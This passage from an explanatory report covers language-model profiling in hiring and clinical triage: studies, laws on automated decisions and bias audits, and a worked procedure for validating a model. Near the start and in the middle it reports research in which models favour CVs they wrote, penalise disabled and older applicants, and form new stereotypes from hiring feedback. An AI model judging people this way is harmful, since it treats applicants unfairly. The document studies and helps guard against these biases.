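*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* reports that models preferred CVs they had written to those written by people. In simulations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own CVs. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) reports that, in tests of 29 models on 177 occupations, the models favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. Disabled candidates also gained the least from better credentials, so they could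 not easily offset the penalty.

### Rejected by every employer

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when many employers buy their screening from one company. It uses records of 4.2 million real applications that 3.4 million people made between 2018 and 2022 to 156 employers, all of which used the vendor pymetrics.

Pymetrics screened job applicants without using a language model. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each job, the company trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its own database. The model then scored each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5. On average it turned down 41.8% of applications, and employers rarely considered the rejected applications further.

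Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, about 3% (0.418⁴) would have got none. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendation. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison, using each position's own rejection rate, and also found more applicants rejected by every position than chance would produce.

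Some employers used exactly the same model, but few people applied to two of them. When several employers rejected the same person, a more common reason was probably that pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for other jobs. Poor results from one session could therefore count against someone at several companies during that time.

The excess does not prove that the software was at fault. Many employers would reject an unsuitable applicant under any competent system, and the researchers had no independent measure of who was suitable. They point out that rejections looked independent in the US experiment with 83,000 invented applications. But the experimenters had designed those applications to be about equally appealing, so few were weak enough for every employer to reject. The experiment is therefore a poor comparison for real applicants, who differ much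 more.

The researchers also had pymetrics score 939 of the applicants with 495 models. Even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 of them. But people apply for a limited range of jobs. In a simulation that accounted for this, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

### Language models that agree with one another

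Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, looked for the same problem in language models. They presented ten open models with a job and two invented candidates, and asked which candidate to call for an interview. They repeated this for 76 occupations, changing one candidate's name and graduation date to signal race, gender and age. They counted that candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other candidate more than half the time.

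The researchers tested each model before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give useful answers. Post-training raised the exclusion rate from 5.6% to 17.3%. If each model had favoured one of the two candidates at random, the rate would have been about 1%.

Most of the increase occurred because, after post-training, the models' choices depended more on how well the candidates' skills, degrees and job titles matched the job. Employers want this, and it made the models agree more about which candidates were better. But eight of the ten models also became less favourable to older candidates. The exclusion rate after post-training was 20.1% for candidates over 45 and 14.5% for those under 35.

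Being excluded in this test means losing to one particular rival, the same one for all ten models. In real hiring, the rivals would differ from job to job, so the 17.3% does not estimate how many people would be unable to find work. The models were also fairly small, with 14 to 35 billion parameters.

Choosing a different model provider may not give an employer an independent assessment of applicants. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated a labour market in which firms used either the same model or different ones. According to Bone and colleagues, it found that some applicants were rejected by every model.

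*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a shared system excludes more people overall. Suppose three firms have one job each and four people apply to all of them. If the firms rank the applicants identically and hire one after another, they hire the top three in order, so the third-ranked applicant gets a job despite two rejections. One person would be left without a job however the firms ranked them, but the shared ranking changes who that is. This matters most if it is usually someone from the same social group.

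This argument depends on firms hiring the best applicant still available. It works less well for an employer with a fixed cut-off, like Dana's, who would reject her with a score of 69 even if every other applicant had taken a job elsewhere.

### Stereotypes learned from hiring results

A model can also develop a bias while it is in use. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, tested this with a game that psychologists had designed for people. The model plays a hiring consultant in a fictional city whose residents come from four villages. In each of 40 rounds, it sees a vacancy, such as doctor or cashier, and picks an applicant from one of the villages. It is then told whether the hire succeeded, and earns a point if so.

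The villages are invented, so the model should have no existing stereotypes about them. All four groups are equally likely to succeed, and in the main version 90% of hires do. Suppose the model picks a Tufa as its first doctor and earns a point. Picking a Tufa again seems sensible and will usually earn another point. After ten rounds of this, the model has good evidence that Tufas make good doctors but none about the other three groups, who would have done just as well.

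The models sorted the groups into separate kinds of jobs more strongly than human players did, and newer and larger models did so more than older ones. OpenAI's o3 was the most extreme of the 15 models, according to the Gizmodo article *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026).

Lowering the success rate to 10% made some models much fairer, probably because frequent failures led them to try other groups. This isn't a practical remedy, since no employer wants most of its hires to fail. When Wu and colleagues used success rates that GPT-4o rated as realistic for each job, its choices became uneven again.

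In a similar task, the models assigned refugees to Canadian cities. Adding each person's age and education reduced sorting by ethnic group more than adding hair colour and tattoo shape did, but some models still relied on ethnicity.

Asking the models to be fair had a limited effect, but a bonus for variety worked much better. The first hire from a group in a given type of job earned one extra point, the second half a point, and the third one-third of a point. With this bonus, almost all the models spread the groups more evenly than random choice would have. Wu and colleagues warn that such a bonus could reduce the number of successful hires if the groups really differed in their success rates, for example because of education.

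The bias in this game depends on the model seeing the results of its earlier choices. An employer who scores each applicant in a separate request avoids it, but one who adds a history of good and bad hires to the prompt could create the same bias.

### Reviewers who follow the recommendation

Employers often rely on human review to catch a model's mistakes. In one survey, 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they rejected no applicants without human review (University of Washington, 2025).

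*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such review works. The researchers recruited 575 people online, 528 of whom gave usable data. For each job, participants had up to four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two were white men, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men with similar qualifications, and the fifth was unqualified, so participants had to favour one racial group. The researchers made up the AI recommendations and controlled how biased they were. The table shows the results for high-status jobs.

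| Recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Chance that participants chose more white candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Only the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants showed no racial preference without recommendations, but when given moderately biased ones, they reproduced the bias almost exactly. In some conditions, the recommendations influenced even participants who considered them poor.

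The test was hard for reviewers because the four main candidates were about equally good and following the AI had no downside. It does not show whether people would overrule an AI that preferred a clearly weaker candidate. Most participants also had little or no hiring experience, and the researchers left out the 15% of trials in which participants chose the unqualified candidate.

In a study for the European Commission, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with an AI's advice. The professionals followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) reported that the fair AI reduced gender bias but did not remove the influence of the professionals' own prejudices.

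A better model can make reviewers perform worse. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when the AI was good. The explanation offered is that people stop paying attention when the advice is usually right. An employer can avoid part of this problem by having reviewers judge each application before they see the model's score.

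### Inferring what people did not say

Some profiling is harmful even when it is correct. Suppose an employer uses a model that infers from 250 words Dana wrote that she has been depressed. If the inference is right, the employer has learned something about her health that she chose not to disclose, and may hold it against her, store it or pass it on to someone else. If it is wrong, the employer may reject her for an illness she does not have, and she cannot correct the mistake because nobody has told her about it.

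Better accuracy therefore reduces the harm from misclassification and increases the harm to privacy. Evidence of validity normally counts in a system's favour, but here it would show that the system is good at revealing private information.

Leaving a question off the application form does not prevent this, because a CV contains many other clues, as Keita and colleagues' test of ethnicity showed.

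Employers sometimes infer such attributes for a good reason, to check their own systems for bias. The ICO, the UK regulator, audited providers of AI recruitment tools and reported in November 2024 that some had estimated applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names. It found these estimates too inaccurate for monitoring bias, and providers had often made them without the applicants' knowledge. As the training course example showed, wrong labels usually make a gap between groups look smaller than it is. Asking applicants directly is more accurate, and it leaves them free to decline.

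### Age checks, visas and layoffs

In January 2026 OpenAI began to estimate whether ChatGPT users are under 18, using signals such as the times of day they are active and how long they have had their accounts. An adult mistaken for a teenager gets a restricted version. To appeal, they have to hand over more personal data by sending a selfie to an identity-checking company. OpenAI did not give an error rate in its announcement.

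The news site Axios reported in March 2025 that the US State Department planned to use AI to review foreign students' social media accounts and revoke the visas of those who seemed to support Hamas. If few students do, even a fairly accurate system would produce mostly false alarms, because it would be checking so many students who don't.

Yildirim reports that Meta employees have sued over layoffs, claiming that the company relied on an AI system biased against people with disabilities and people who had taken protected medical or family leave. A court would have to establish whether that is true.

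None of these accounts shows that a language model made the judgements, so the earlier evidence about prompts and sampling may not apply to them. The problems of false alarms and private inferences still apply.

### Duties under each law

The table summarises the main duties that apply to profiling in hiring. "Solely automated" means no person takes a meaningful part in the decision.

| Law | Accuracy | Consistency | Bias testing | Explanation | Human review |
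| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Personal data must be accurate | No specific rule | No specific rule | Yes, for solely automated decisions | On request, for solely automated decisions |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes, of the data | Yes | People must be able to oversee the system |
| UK data protection law | Personal data must be accurate | No specific rule | The ICO recommends it | Yes, for solely automated decisions | On request, for solely automated decisions |
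| New York City's Local Law 144 | No | No | Yes, every year | Notice only | No |
| California's privacy rules, from January 2027 | Only for one exemption | No | Only for one exemption | On request | One alternative to an opt-out |
| US federal employment law | Only if the tool disadvantages a group | No | No specific rule | No | No |

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation can make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

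In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank relied heavily on it. The case concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA, which calculated people's scores, while banks decided whether to lend. The ruling weakens an employer's argument that Article 22 does not apply because a recruiter makes the final choice. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells applicant scores, and experiments like Wilson and colleagues' are relevant evidence of how heavily recruiters rely on such scores.

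In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of how the system had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If a company claims its method is a trade secret, a court or regulator has to weigh that claim against the person's right to know.

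The court suggested that it might be enough to explain how different personal data would have changed the result. That kind of explanation suits a fixed formula better than a language model. Dana might be told that a forklift licence would have raised her score from 68 to 72, although running the same application again could have raised it just as much. An honest explanation would also have to include how much the score varies when the application stays the same.

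The GDPR also gives extra protection to sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion. In 2022 the court ruled that this protection covers data from which someone can infer such facts. The rules therefore apply to an employer who uses a model to guess at an applicant's health, even if the applicant never mentioned it.

### The AI Act and its later deadline

The EU's AI Act treats systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. It exempts some systems that perform only minor tasks, but not if they profile people. Software that scores an applicant's personality would therefore be high-risk even if a recruiter gave the score little weight.

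The EU AI Act's duties for systems used in employment, education, credit and law enforcement now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. The delay comes from an amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Articles written before the change, including Bommasani and colleagues' paper, give the old date.

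From then on, a high-risk system must have an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout its life. This is the only law in the table that explicitly requires consistency. The Act does not set numerical thresholds, so it is unclear whether a system that gives the same CV scores of 5.5 and 7.23 would comply. Providers must also examine their data for possible biases. The amendment makes this easier by widening the legal grounds for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

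The Act requires that people be able to oversee the system and warns that they may rely on it too much. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns this requirement into questions for employers, such as whether more than one person reviews each case, whether reviewers can correct a ranking, and whether the system records their changes. An employer could answer yes to all of these even if reviewers almost never disagreed with the system. Employers would learn more by counting how often reviewers overrule the system and checking whether they are right when they do.

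Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that rests on objective facts linked to a crime. The Act also bans most systems that infer emotions at work from biometric data such as a face or voice. That ban doesn't cover a system that estimates anxiety from a written answer.

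### The United Kingdom

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the restriction on solely automated decisions in the UK's version of the GDPR. Employers can generally make such decisions if they tell applicants and let them contest the result and ask for human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

The ICO made almost 300 recommendations after auditing recruitment tools. It told providers and recruiters to monitor the tools for accuracy and bias problems, collect only the data they need, and explain to applicants how the AI uses their information. In these recommendations, the ICO treats accuracy as part of fairness but sets no minimum correlation with job performance or maximum flip rate.

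### How pooling can hide discrimination

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool without an independent bias audit whose results they have published, as *BiasLab* (2026) summarises it. Auditors calculate an impact ratio for each group:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

Under US federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination, known as adverse impact, if the difference is also statistically significant. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum.

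The result depends on which applicants the auditor puts together. In this invented example, 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each job.

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warehouse job | 80 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Finance job | 30 | 60 | 0.50 |
| Both jobs together | 110 | 110 | 1.00 |

The finance tool selects Black applicants half as often as white applicants, although the combined figures look perfectly fair. The warehouse tool disadvantages white applicants, whose ratio is 0.63.

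Bommasani and colleagues found the same effect in the pymetrics data. With all positions combined, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, well above the warning level. When they analysed each position separately, 10.6% of those with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3% against Asian applicants. If Black and Asian applicants for these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have received a recommendation.

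Stanford HAI's May 2026 article about the research, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, states that 26% of Black applicants applied for positions with adverse impact against them. In the paper, 31% of Black applicants did so, and 26% is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to such positions. Only about 40% of all applicants had stated their race, so the extent of the problem is uncertain.

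New York's guidance lets a vendor combine data from several employers for one audit, and its example seems to merge all positions. Bommasani and colleagues recommend separate figures for each position. They also cite research showing that employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law covers them.

### Court cases and state rules

In the United States, applicants can also sue under general discrimination law. In 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a case brought by the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission over software that automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60 (The AI Downside, *AI Is Screening Your CV*, 2026). That simple age rule was easy to prove. It is much harder to show that a language model disadvantaged older applicants when no rule mentions age.

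The most important pending case is against Workday, whose software many large employers use to process job applications. The plaintiffs claim that its screening tools discriminate, and in May 2025 a federal judge in California let the age claims proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. The case was still unresolved in July 2026, when Yildirim wrote about it. The applicants rely partly on what individual employers did, but because they are also suing the vendor, a judgment could affect many employers at once.

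The plaintiffs in another suit, filed in January 2026 against the hiring-software company Eightfold, argue that applicant scores are consumer reports, like credit reports. If they win, applicants could demand to see their scores and dispute mistakes in them.

California's employment discrimination law has explicitly covered automated systems since October 2025. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years, and a court can consider whether they tested for bias. From January 2027, the state's privacy rules will require many businesses to notify applicants before using software that replaces human judgement, and to explain its results on request. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, but in 2025 it postponed the law's main duties until June 2026.

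### Audits that a coin toss would pass

A tool can do well on a bias audit without being reliable or valid. If an employer tossed a coin for each applicant, men and women, and Black and white applicants, would all have a 50% chance of an interview. With enough applicants, every impact ratio would be close to 1, even though a coin toss has no reliability or validity. A tool that counts the letters in each application would probably also do well, and it would be perfectly consistent but still not valid.

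*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) argues that auditors should test whether a CV screener is competent as well as whether it is fair. US federal law requires evidence of competence only when a selection method has adverse impact, in which case the employer needs a validity study to show that the method is related to the job. An employer whose tool is equally inaccurate for all groups does not have to show that it predicts job performance.

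Federal enforcement of this rule is also uncertain. A 2025 executive order from President Trump called for less use of adverse impact as a basis for legal claims. California's new privacy rules come closer to a general test, because they exempt a hiring tool from the duty to offer an opt-out only if it works for the employer's purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer who relied on that exemption for Dana's conscientiousness score would need evidence that the score relates to supervising a warehouse shift.

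## Validating a profiling system for a stated use

Psychologists wrote rules for collecting this kind of evidence long before language models existed. In the United States, the main ones are the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). The Standards require separate evidence of validity for each use of a score. The 2014 edition has been free to read since March 2021, according to NCME's *Testing Standards* page, and a committee is now revising it.

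Psychologists who design hiring tests also have the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology's (SIOP's) *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018), which follow the 2014 Standards. In May 2026 SIOP announced *How to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence (AI) Based Employment Tools from Vendors*, a guide for employers from the SIOP Foundation and CHRO Association. It tells employers to require a validity study in their own organisation, because vendors may present only their most successful studies. Much of the guide's favourable evidence on scoring applications concerns deterministic programs, which, unlike language models, always give the same output for the same input.

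In August 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft framework to help organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). There is still little guidance specific to language models, and *Evaluating LLM-Based Coders in Psychological Assessment* (2026) describes the standards for evaluating their scoring accuracy as limited. The procedure below combines the professional guidance with recent research and uses an invented clinic as an example.

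### The use and the cost of each error

The clinic interviews 2,000 new patients a year, who then wait about six weeks to see a clinician. Roughly one in ten should be seen sooner. A nurse now skims the intake forms and picks people for early review. The clinic wants a language model to read the interview transcripts and flag patients for a clinician to review within two days. Clinicians have time to review 20% of patients early. Anyone in immediate danger goes through the emergency procedure regardless of the model's output.

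The clinic writes down this use and the uses it prohibits. A flag can move a patient forward, but nobody may use it as a diagnosis or as a reason to refuse care.

A missed urgent patient waits six weeks, while a false alarm costs a clinician half an hour. The staff decide that one miss is as bad as ten false alarms:

$$\text{cost} = 10 \times \text{misses} + \text{false alarms}$$

The number 10 is a value judgement, and another clinic might choose 50. Using plain accuracy would still involve a value judgement, but a less visible one. For example, a system that flagged nobody would be 90% accurate but would miss every urgent patient.

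*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) recommends setting a target before starting and basing it on the intended use. Otherwise, it is tempting to accept whatever the model achieves as good enough. For example, a clinic might decide that the model may flag at most 20% of patients and must find at least 70% of the urgent ones, even at the lower end of the margin of error.

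### Defining "urgent" and labelling the interviews

"Urgent" is a different construct from "severely depressed", because someone with severe but stable depression may be able to wait. The clinic defines a patient as urgent if the interview shows a current risk of suicide, signs of psychosis, inability to look after oneself or danger to a child. It adds rules for difficult cases, such as a suicide attempt years ago with no suicidal thoughts now.

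Experienced raters often follow rules that nobody has written down. In *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models*, Anglin, Milan and colleagues (2026) had a model identify negative core beliefs, which are sweeping negative judgements about oneself, other people or the world. They read some of the texts to find such rules and added them to the candidate instructions for the model. One rule was that a belief does not count if the writer no longer holds it.

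Two trained clinicians then read each interview separately, without seeing the model's output or the nurse's decision, and a third settles disagreements. If each of 1,500 interviews takes 15 minutes to read, the two readings alone take 750 hours, which is probably the most expensive part of the project.

Suppose the two clinicians each call 10% of patients urgent and agree on 94% of patients. Their kappa is 0.67. They agree that 7% of patients are urgent, so each finds only 70% of the patients the other considers urgent. Fang and colleagues warn that near-perfect agreement from a model is not a realistic goal where people agree only moderately. If the clinicians agreed much less, the clinic would have to improve the definition of "urgent" before testing any model.

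The clinic also records which patients have a crisis within six weeks. This evidence doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the transcript, but it can leave out urgent patients, because early care can prevent their crises.

### Choosing the prompt on one sample

Anglin and colleagues built 50 prompts for each of three constructs by randomly combining descriptions of the context, wordings of the task, definitions and rules. They tested every prompt on one set of human-labelled texts, then checked the best and worst prompts on another set. For negative core beliefs, OpenAI's gpt-5.4 had an F1 of 0.55 with the worst prompt and 0.83 with the best. Adding labelled examples to the worst prompt raised its F1 to 0.81. Common techniques, such as telling the model that it is a psychologist or asking it to reason first, had small and inconsistent effects.

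Most instructions involved a trade-off between precision (the share of positive labels that were right) and recall (the share of real cases found). For example, one rule excluded negative remarks about particular individuals from core beliefs. Prompts with this rule had 0.11 higher precision but 0.13 lower recall. Of 71 components tested, only three improved both, each by 0.01. The clinic should therefore choose its prompt using its own formula for weighting misses and false alarms. F1 weights them equally, so it could favour a prompt that misses too many urgent patients.

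Picking the best of many prompts also tends to overstate how well it will do on new cases. Suppose ten prompts each find 80% of urgent patients in the long run, and the clinic tests them on 35 urgent patients. If their errors are unrelated, the best of the ten will score about 90% on average, by luck. Real prompts share many errors, so the effect is smaller. In Anglin and colleagues' study, the scores of the final choices fell from 0.93, 0.90 and 0.91 on the data used to select them to 0.92, 0.85 and 0.85 on new texts. Drops of this size could be chance, but all three were in the expected direction.

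Fang and colleagues recommend dividing the labelled cases into three parts:

- *Explore* (10–20%): read the model's mistakes and rewrite the prompt freely.
- *Select* (40–60%): compare a fixed list of prompts and pick one, with no further rewriting.
- *Evaluate* (20–30%): test the chosen prompt once, on cases that played no part in choosing it.

In their example of exploring, a model rated how specific students' study goals were, from 0 to 2. It matched the experts on three of ten conversations and was one point too high on the other seven. In one explanation, it praised a goal as measurable and actionable, which are different qualities from specificity, so the prompt had not defined "specific" clearly enough. Revising the prompt raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.22 to 0.89. An alpha from conversations that guided the revisions is likely to be too high, which is why the third part is needed.

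The clinic uses 150 past interviews to explore and 350 to select, and keeps 1,000 for the final test. This final share is larger than Fang and colleagues suggest, because only one patient in ten is urgent and 30% of the 1,500 interviews would contain only about 45 urgent patients. If a patient has several interviews, the clinic puts them all in the same part, so the test contains only new people. The clinic then freezes the configuration, including the transcription software and the cut-off.

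### Consistency before agreement with people

Consistency tests need no human labels, so the clinic runs them before it uses up its final sample. It repeats identical requests, rewords the prompt, changes the order of the criteria, alters the hidden date, swaps patients' names and tries a second model. It also renames the labels to check whether the model follows the definition.

Suppose the clinic scores 100 different interviews twice and no flag changes. A true flip rate near 3% would still be plausible. If the true rate were $f$, the chance of seeing no flips would be $(1-f)^{100}$, which is 5% when $f$ is about 0.03. At this clinic, a 3% rate would affect 60 patients a year. Rerunning one interview 100 times would give information about only that patient.

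Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, offer a more elaborate check. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Choi and colleagues treat each text as a pupil and each version of the prompt as a question. From all the ratings together, they estimate a hidden level for each text, and how strict and how discriminating each prompt version is:

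$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}$$

For the clinic, the left side is the probability that interview $j$ gets an urgency rating of at least $k$ under prompt version $p$. $\theta_j$ is the interview's hidden level, $\beta_{pk}$ is the level at which this probability is 50%, and $\alpha_p$ is how sharply the prompt separates levels.

Suppose the clinic flags ratings of 4 or more. A patient has a level of 1.0, and $\alpha$ is 2. If the original prompt's threshold for a 4 is also 1.0, the patient has a 50% chance of being flagged. If replacing a word in the prompt with a synonym moves the threshold to 1.5, the chance drops to 27%, although nothing about the patient has changed.

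Choi and colleagues make three harmless changes to each prompt: typos, extra line breaks and a few synonyms. The spread of hidden levels within each rating must vary by no more than 10% between versions, and at least 70% of the variation in the estimated levels must reflect differences between texts rather than uncertainty. They compare a model with people only if it meets both criteria. Otherwise, a disagreement could come from either instability or a different understanding of the task.

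None of the seven models tested passed on every criterion. GPT-4o, for example, passed on 6 of 20. On image quality, all the models reached at least 0.80 on the second figure but varied by more than 10% between prompt versions, so their results looked precise under any one wording but changed with the wording. More detailed instructions often helped. The tests covered summaries, conversations, chatbot answers and images, not people, and the models are old by late 2026.

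The method can miss errors that matter to a clinic. If a new prompt wording made every rating stricter by the same amount, the spread within each rating might hardly change, so the clinic should also count how many flags change. The hidden level is what the prompt versions have in common, so it includes any mistake they share. The comparison with people mainly tests whether the two sets of levels have similar distributions, which they could have even if the model gave the high levels to the wrong patients.

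### How many patients the final test needs

For the final test, the model scores the next 1,000 new patients over six months, but nobody at the clinic sees the flags, and the nurse carries on as before. This keeps the model from influencing the patients' care or the raters' labels, and it tests the system on the clinic's own patients, accents and recording equipment.

For a percentage $p$ measured on $n$ cases, the 95% margin of error is about

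$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When a system is 90% accurate, a test on 200 cases gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way, and a test on 900 cases gives about 2. Halving the margin takes about four times as many cases.

The $n$ has to be the number of people the percentage describes. The share of urgent patients the model finds depends only on the urgent patients, and 1,000 interviews include about 100 of them. If the model finds 80, the margin is 8 points, so the true share is probably between 72% and 88%. That just meets the clinic's target. Anglin and colleagues' final test had 277 texts, but only 69 contained negative core beliefs. The model found 84% of these, with a 95% interval from 72% to 93%.

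Each group of patients needs its own calculation. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 patients spoke through an interpreter, 15 of them were urgent, and the model found 12. That is also 80%, but the true share could be from about 52% to 96%. To raise the lower end to 70%, the clinic would need about 60 urgent patients with interpreters, which would take two years of intake. It might reach that number sooner by pooling data with other clinics, but until it does, it has not validated the model for these patients.

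### Against the nurse and a questionnaire

The clinic's patients already fill in a nine-question depression form, so a simple alternative to the model is to flag the 200 with the highest scores. The nurse, the form and the model each flag 200 of the same 1,000 patients, which keeps the workload equal.

| Method | Urgent patients found | Missed | False alarms | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
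| Nurse | 60 | 40 | 140 | 540 |
| Questionnaire | 72 | 28 | 128 | 408 |
| Model | 80 | 20 | 120 | 320 |

Because everyone judged the same patients, the clinic can compare the judgments patient by patient. The model found 28 urgent patients whom the nurse missed, and the nurse found 8 whom the model missed. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11, so the model is very probably better than the nurse.

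The model's advantage over the questionnaire is uncertain. The model found 18 urgent patients whom the questionnaire missed, and the questionnaire found 10 whom the model missed. The difference is 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10. To have an 80% chance of confirming a real difference of this size, the clinic would need around 335 urgent patients, or 3,350 interviews. The questionnaire is the better choice unless the clinic is willing to collect that many. It costs almost nothing, and no model provider can change its scoring, which is a sum of nine answers.

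### When current practice is worse

Suppose a larger test confirms that the model beats the questionnaire. The model would still miss a fifth of urgent patients, or 40 a year, but the nurse misses 80. Each year the clinic waits for a model that misses almost nobody, it leaves about 40 more urgent patients in the ordinary queue than it would with this one.

This argument is sound only if the clinic can show that the model does better than the nurse on the same patients with the same workload, and that no group of patients does worse. The model could do better on average but worse for patients with interpreters. The clinic also has to show that the improvement remains once staff see the flags. In Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment, reviewers copied an AI's biased recommendations, and clinicians might similarly stop worrying about patients without a flag. To test this, the clinic could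 show staff the flags only in randomly chosen weeks and compare how soon urgent patients are seen with and without them.

One reason to keep the nurse is that a nurse who misses a patient on a busy Monday may notice the same patient next time, while a model is more likely to repeat its mistake. Together, the nurse and the model found 88 of the 100 urgent patients. Using both would flag more people than the clinicians have time for, so the clinic would need extra hours or a stricter cut-off.

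### Why there is no universal pass mark

Researchers often judge reliability by standard labels. The labels for kappa come from a 1977 article by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who called values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" but admitted that their divisions were arbitrary. On that scale, the two clinicians' kappa of 0.67 is substantial, although each missed 30% of the patients the other considered urgent. An intraclass correlation of 0.70 is "good" under Domenic Cicchetti's 1994 guidelines but "moderate" under Terry Koo and Mae Li's 2016 guidelines.

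Choi and colleagues also borrowed their cut-offs. The 10% limit is a convention from laboratory chemistry and clinical epidemiology. For the 0.70 cut-off, they cite the psychologist Jum Nunnally, who considered that level adequate for early research but wanted at least 0.90 for important decisions about individuals.

A fixed threshold cannot take account of what the errors cost, how common the condition is or what would happen without the system. Some results should nevertheless stop the clinic from using the model:

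- The trained raters can't agree on who is urgent.
- The model misses the target set in advance, overall or in a group it would be used on. If the group is too small to tell, the clinic leaves that group out.
- Changing a name or another irrelevant detail changes flags clearly more often than repeating the same request does.
- The questionnaire does as well.
- The provider will not identify the model version, so the clinic can't know whether it is using the system it tested.

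### Abstention, appeals and retesting

The clinic needs a rule for patients the model can't handle. A case goes to the nurse if the interview is very short, badly transcribed or conducted through an interpreter, if the answer is unreadable, or if repeated runs disagree. None of these cases may count as "not urgent" by default, and the clinic includes these patients when it reports results.

The SIOP Foundation and CHRO Association advise employers never to screen people on AI scores without human oversight. At the clinic, a clinician sees every patient the model flags, but the model's serious mistakes are among the 800 in every 1,000 it doesn't flag. Any patient, relative or staff member can therefore ask for an early review without showing that the model was wrong. Patients' legal rights to an explanation or a human decision depend on where the clinic is.

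After launch, the clinic rescores the same 100 stored interviews each month and counts how many flags change. It also counts each month's new flags. With about 167 patients a month and a 20% flag rate, there should usually be between 23 and 44 new flags, and a count outside that range is a reason to investigate. Every six months, raters read 200 randomly chosen interviews that the model did not flag, because the clinic would otherwise learn of a miss only when a patient complained or had a crisis. If the model still misses 20 urgent patients per 1,000, about five of those 200 interviews will be from urgent patients.

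A profiling system needs retesting when the model version, prompt, transcription program or cut-off changes, or when the patients change, as they would under a contract to take referrals from a prison. Employers also need to retest because applicants increasingly use language models to write their answers. The SIOP Foundation and CHRO Association advise checking whether applicants who do this are selected more often.

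The clinic can use its 1,000 labelled interviews to compare an old model version with a new one. If it then rewrites the prompt to correct the new version's mistakes on those interviews, the interviews become part of the *Explore* sample, and the clinic has to label new ones for the final test.
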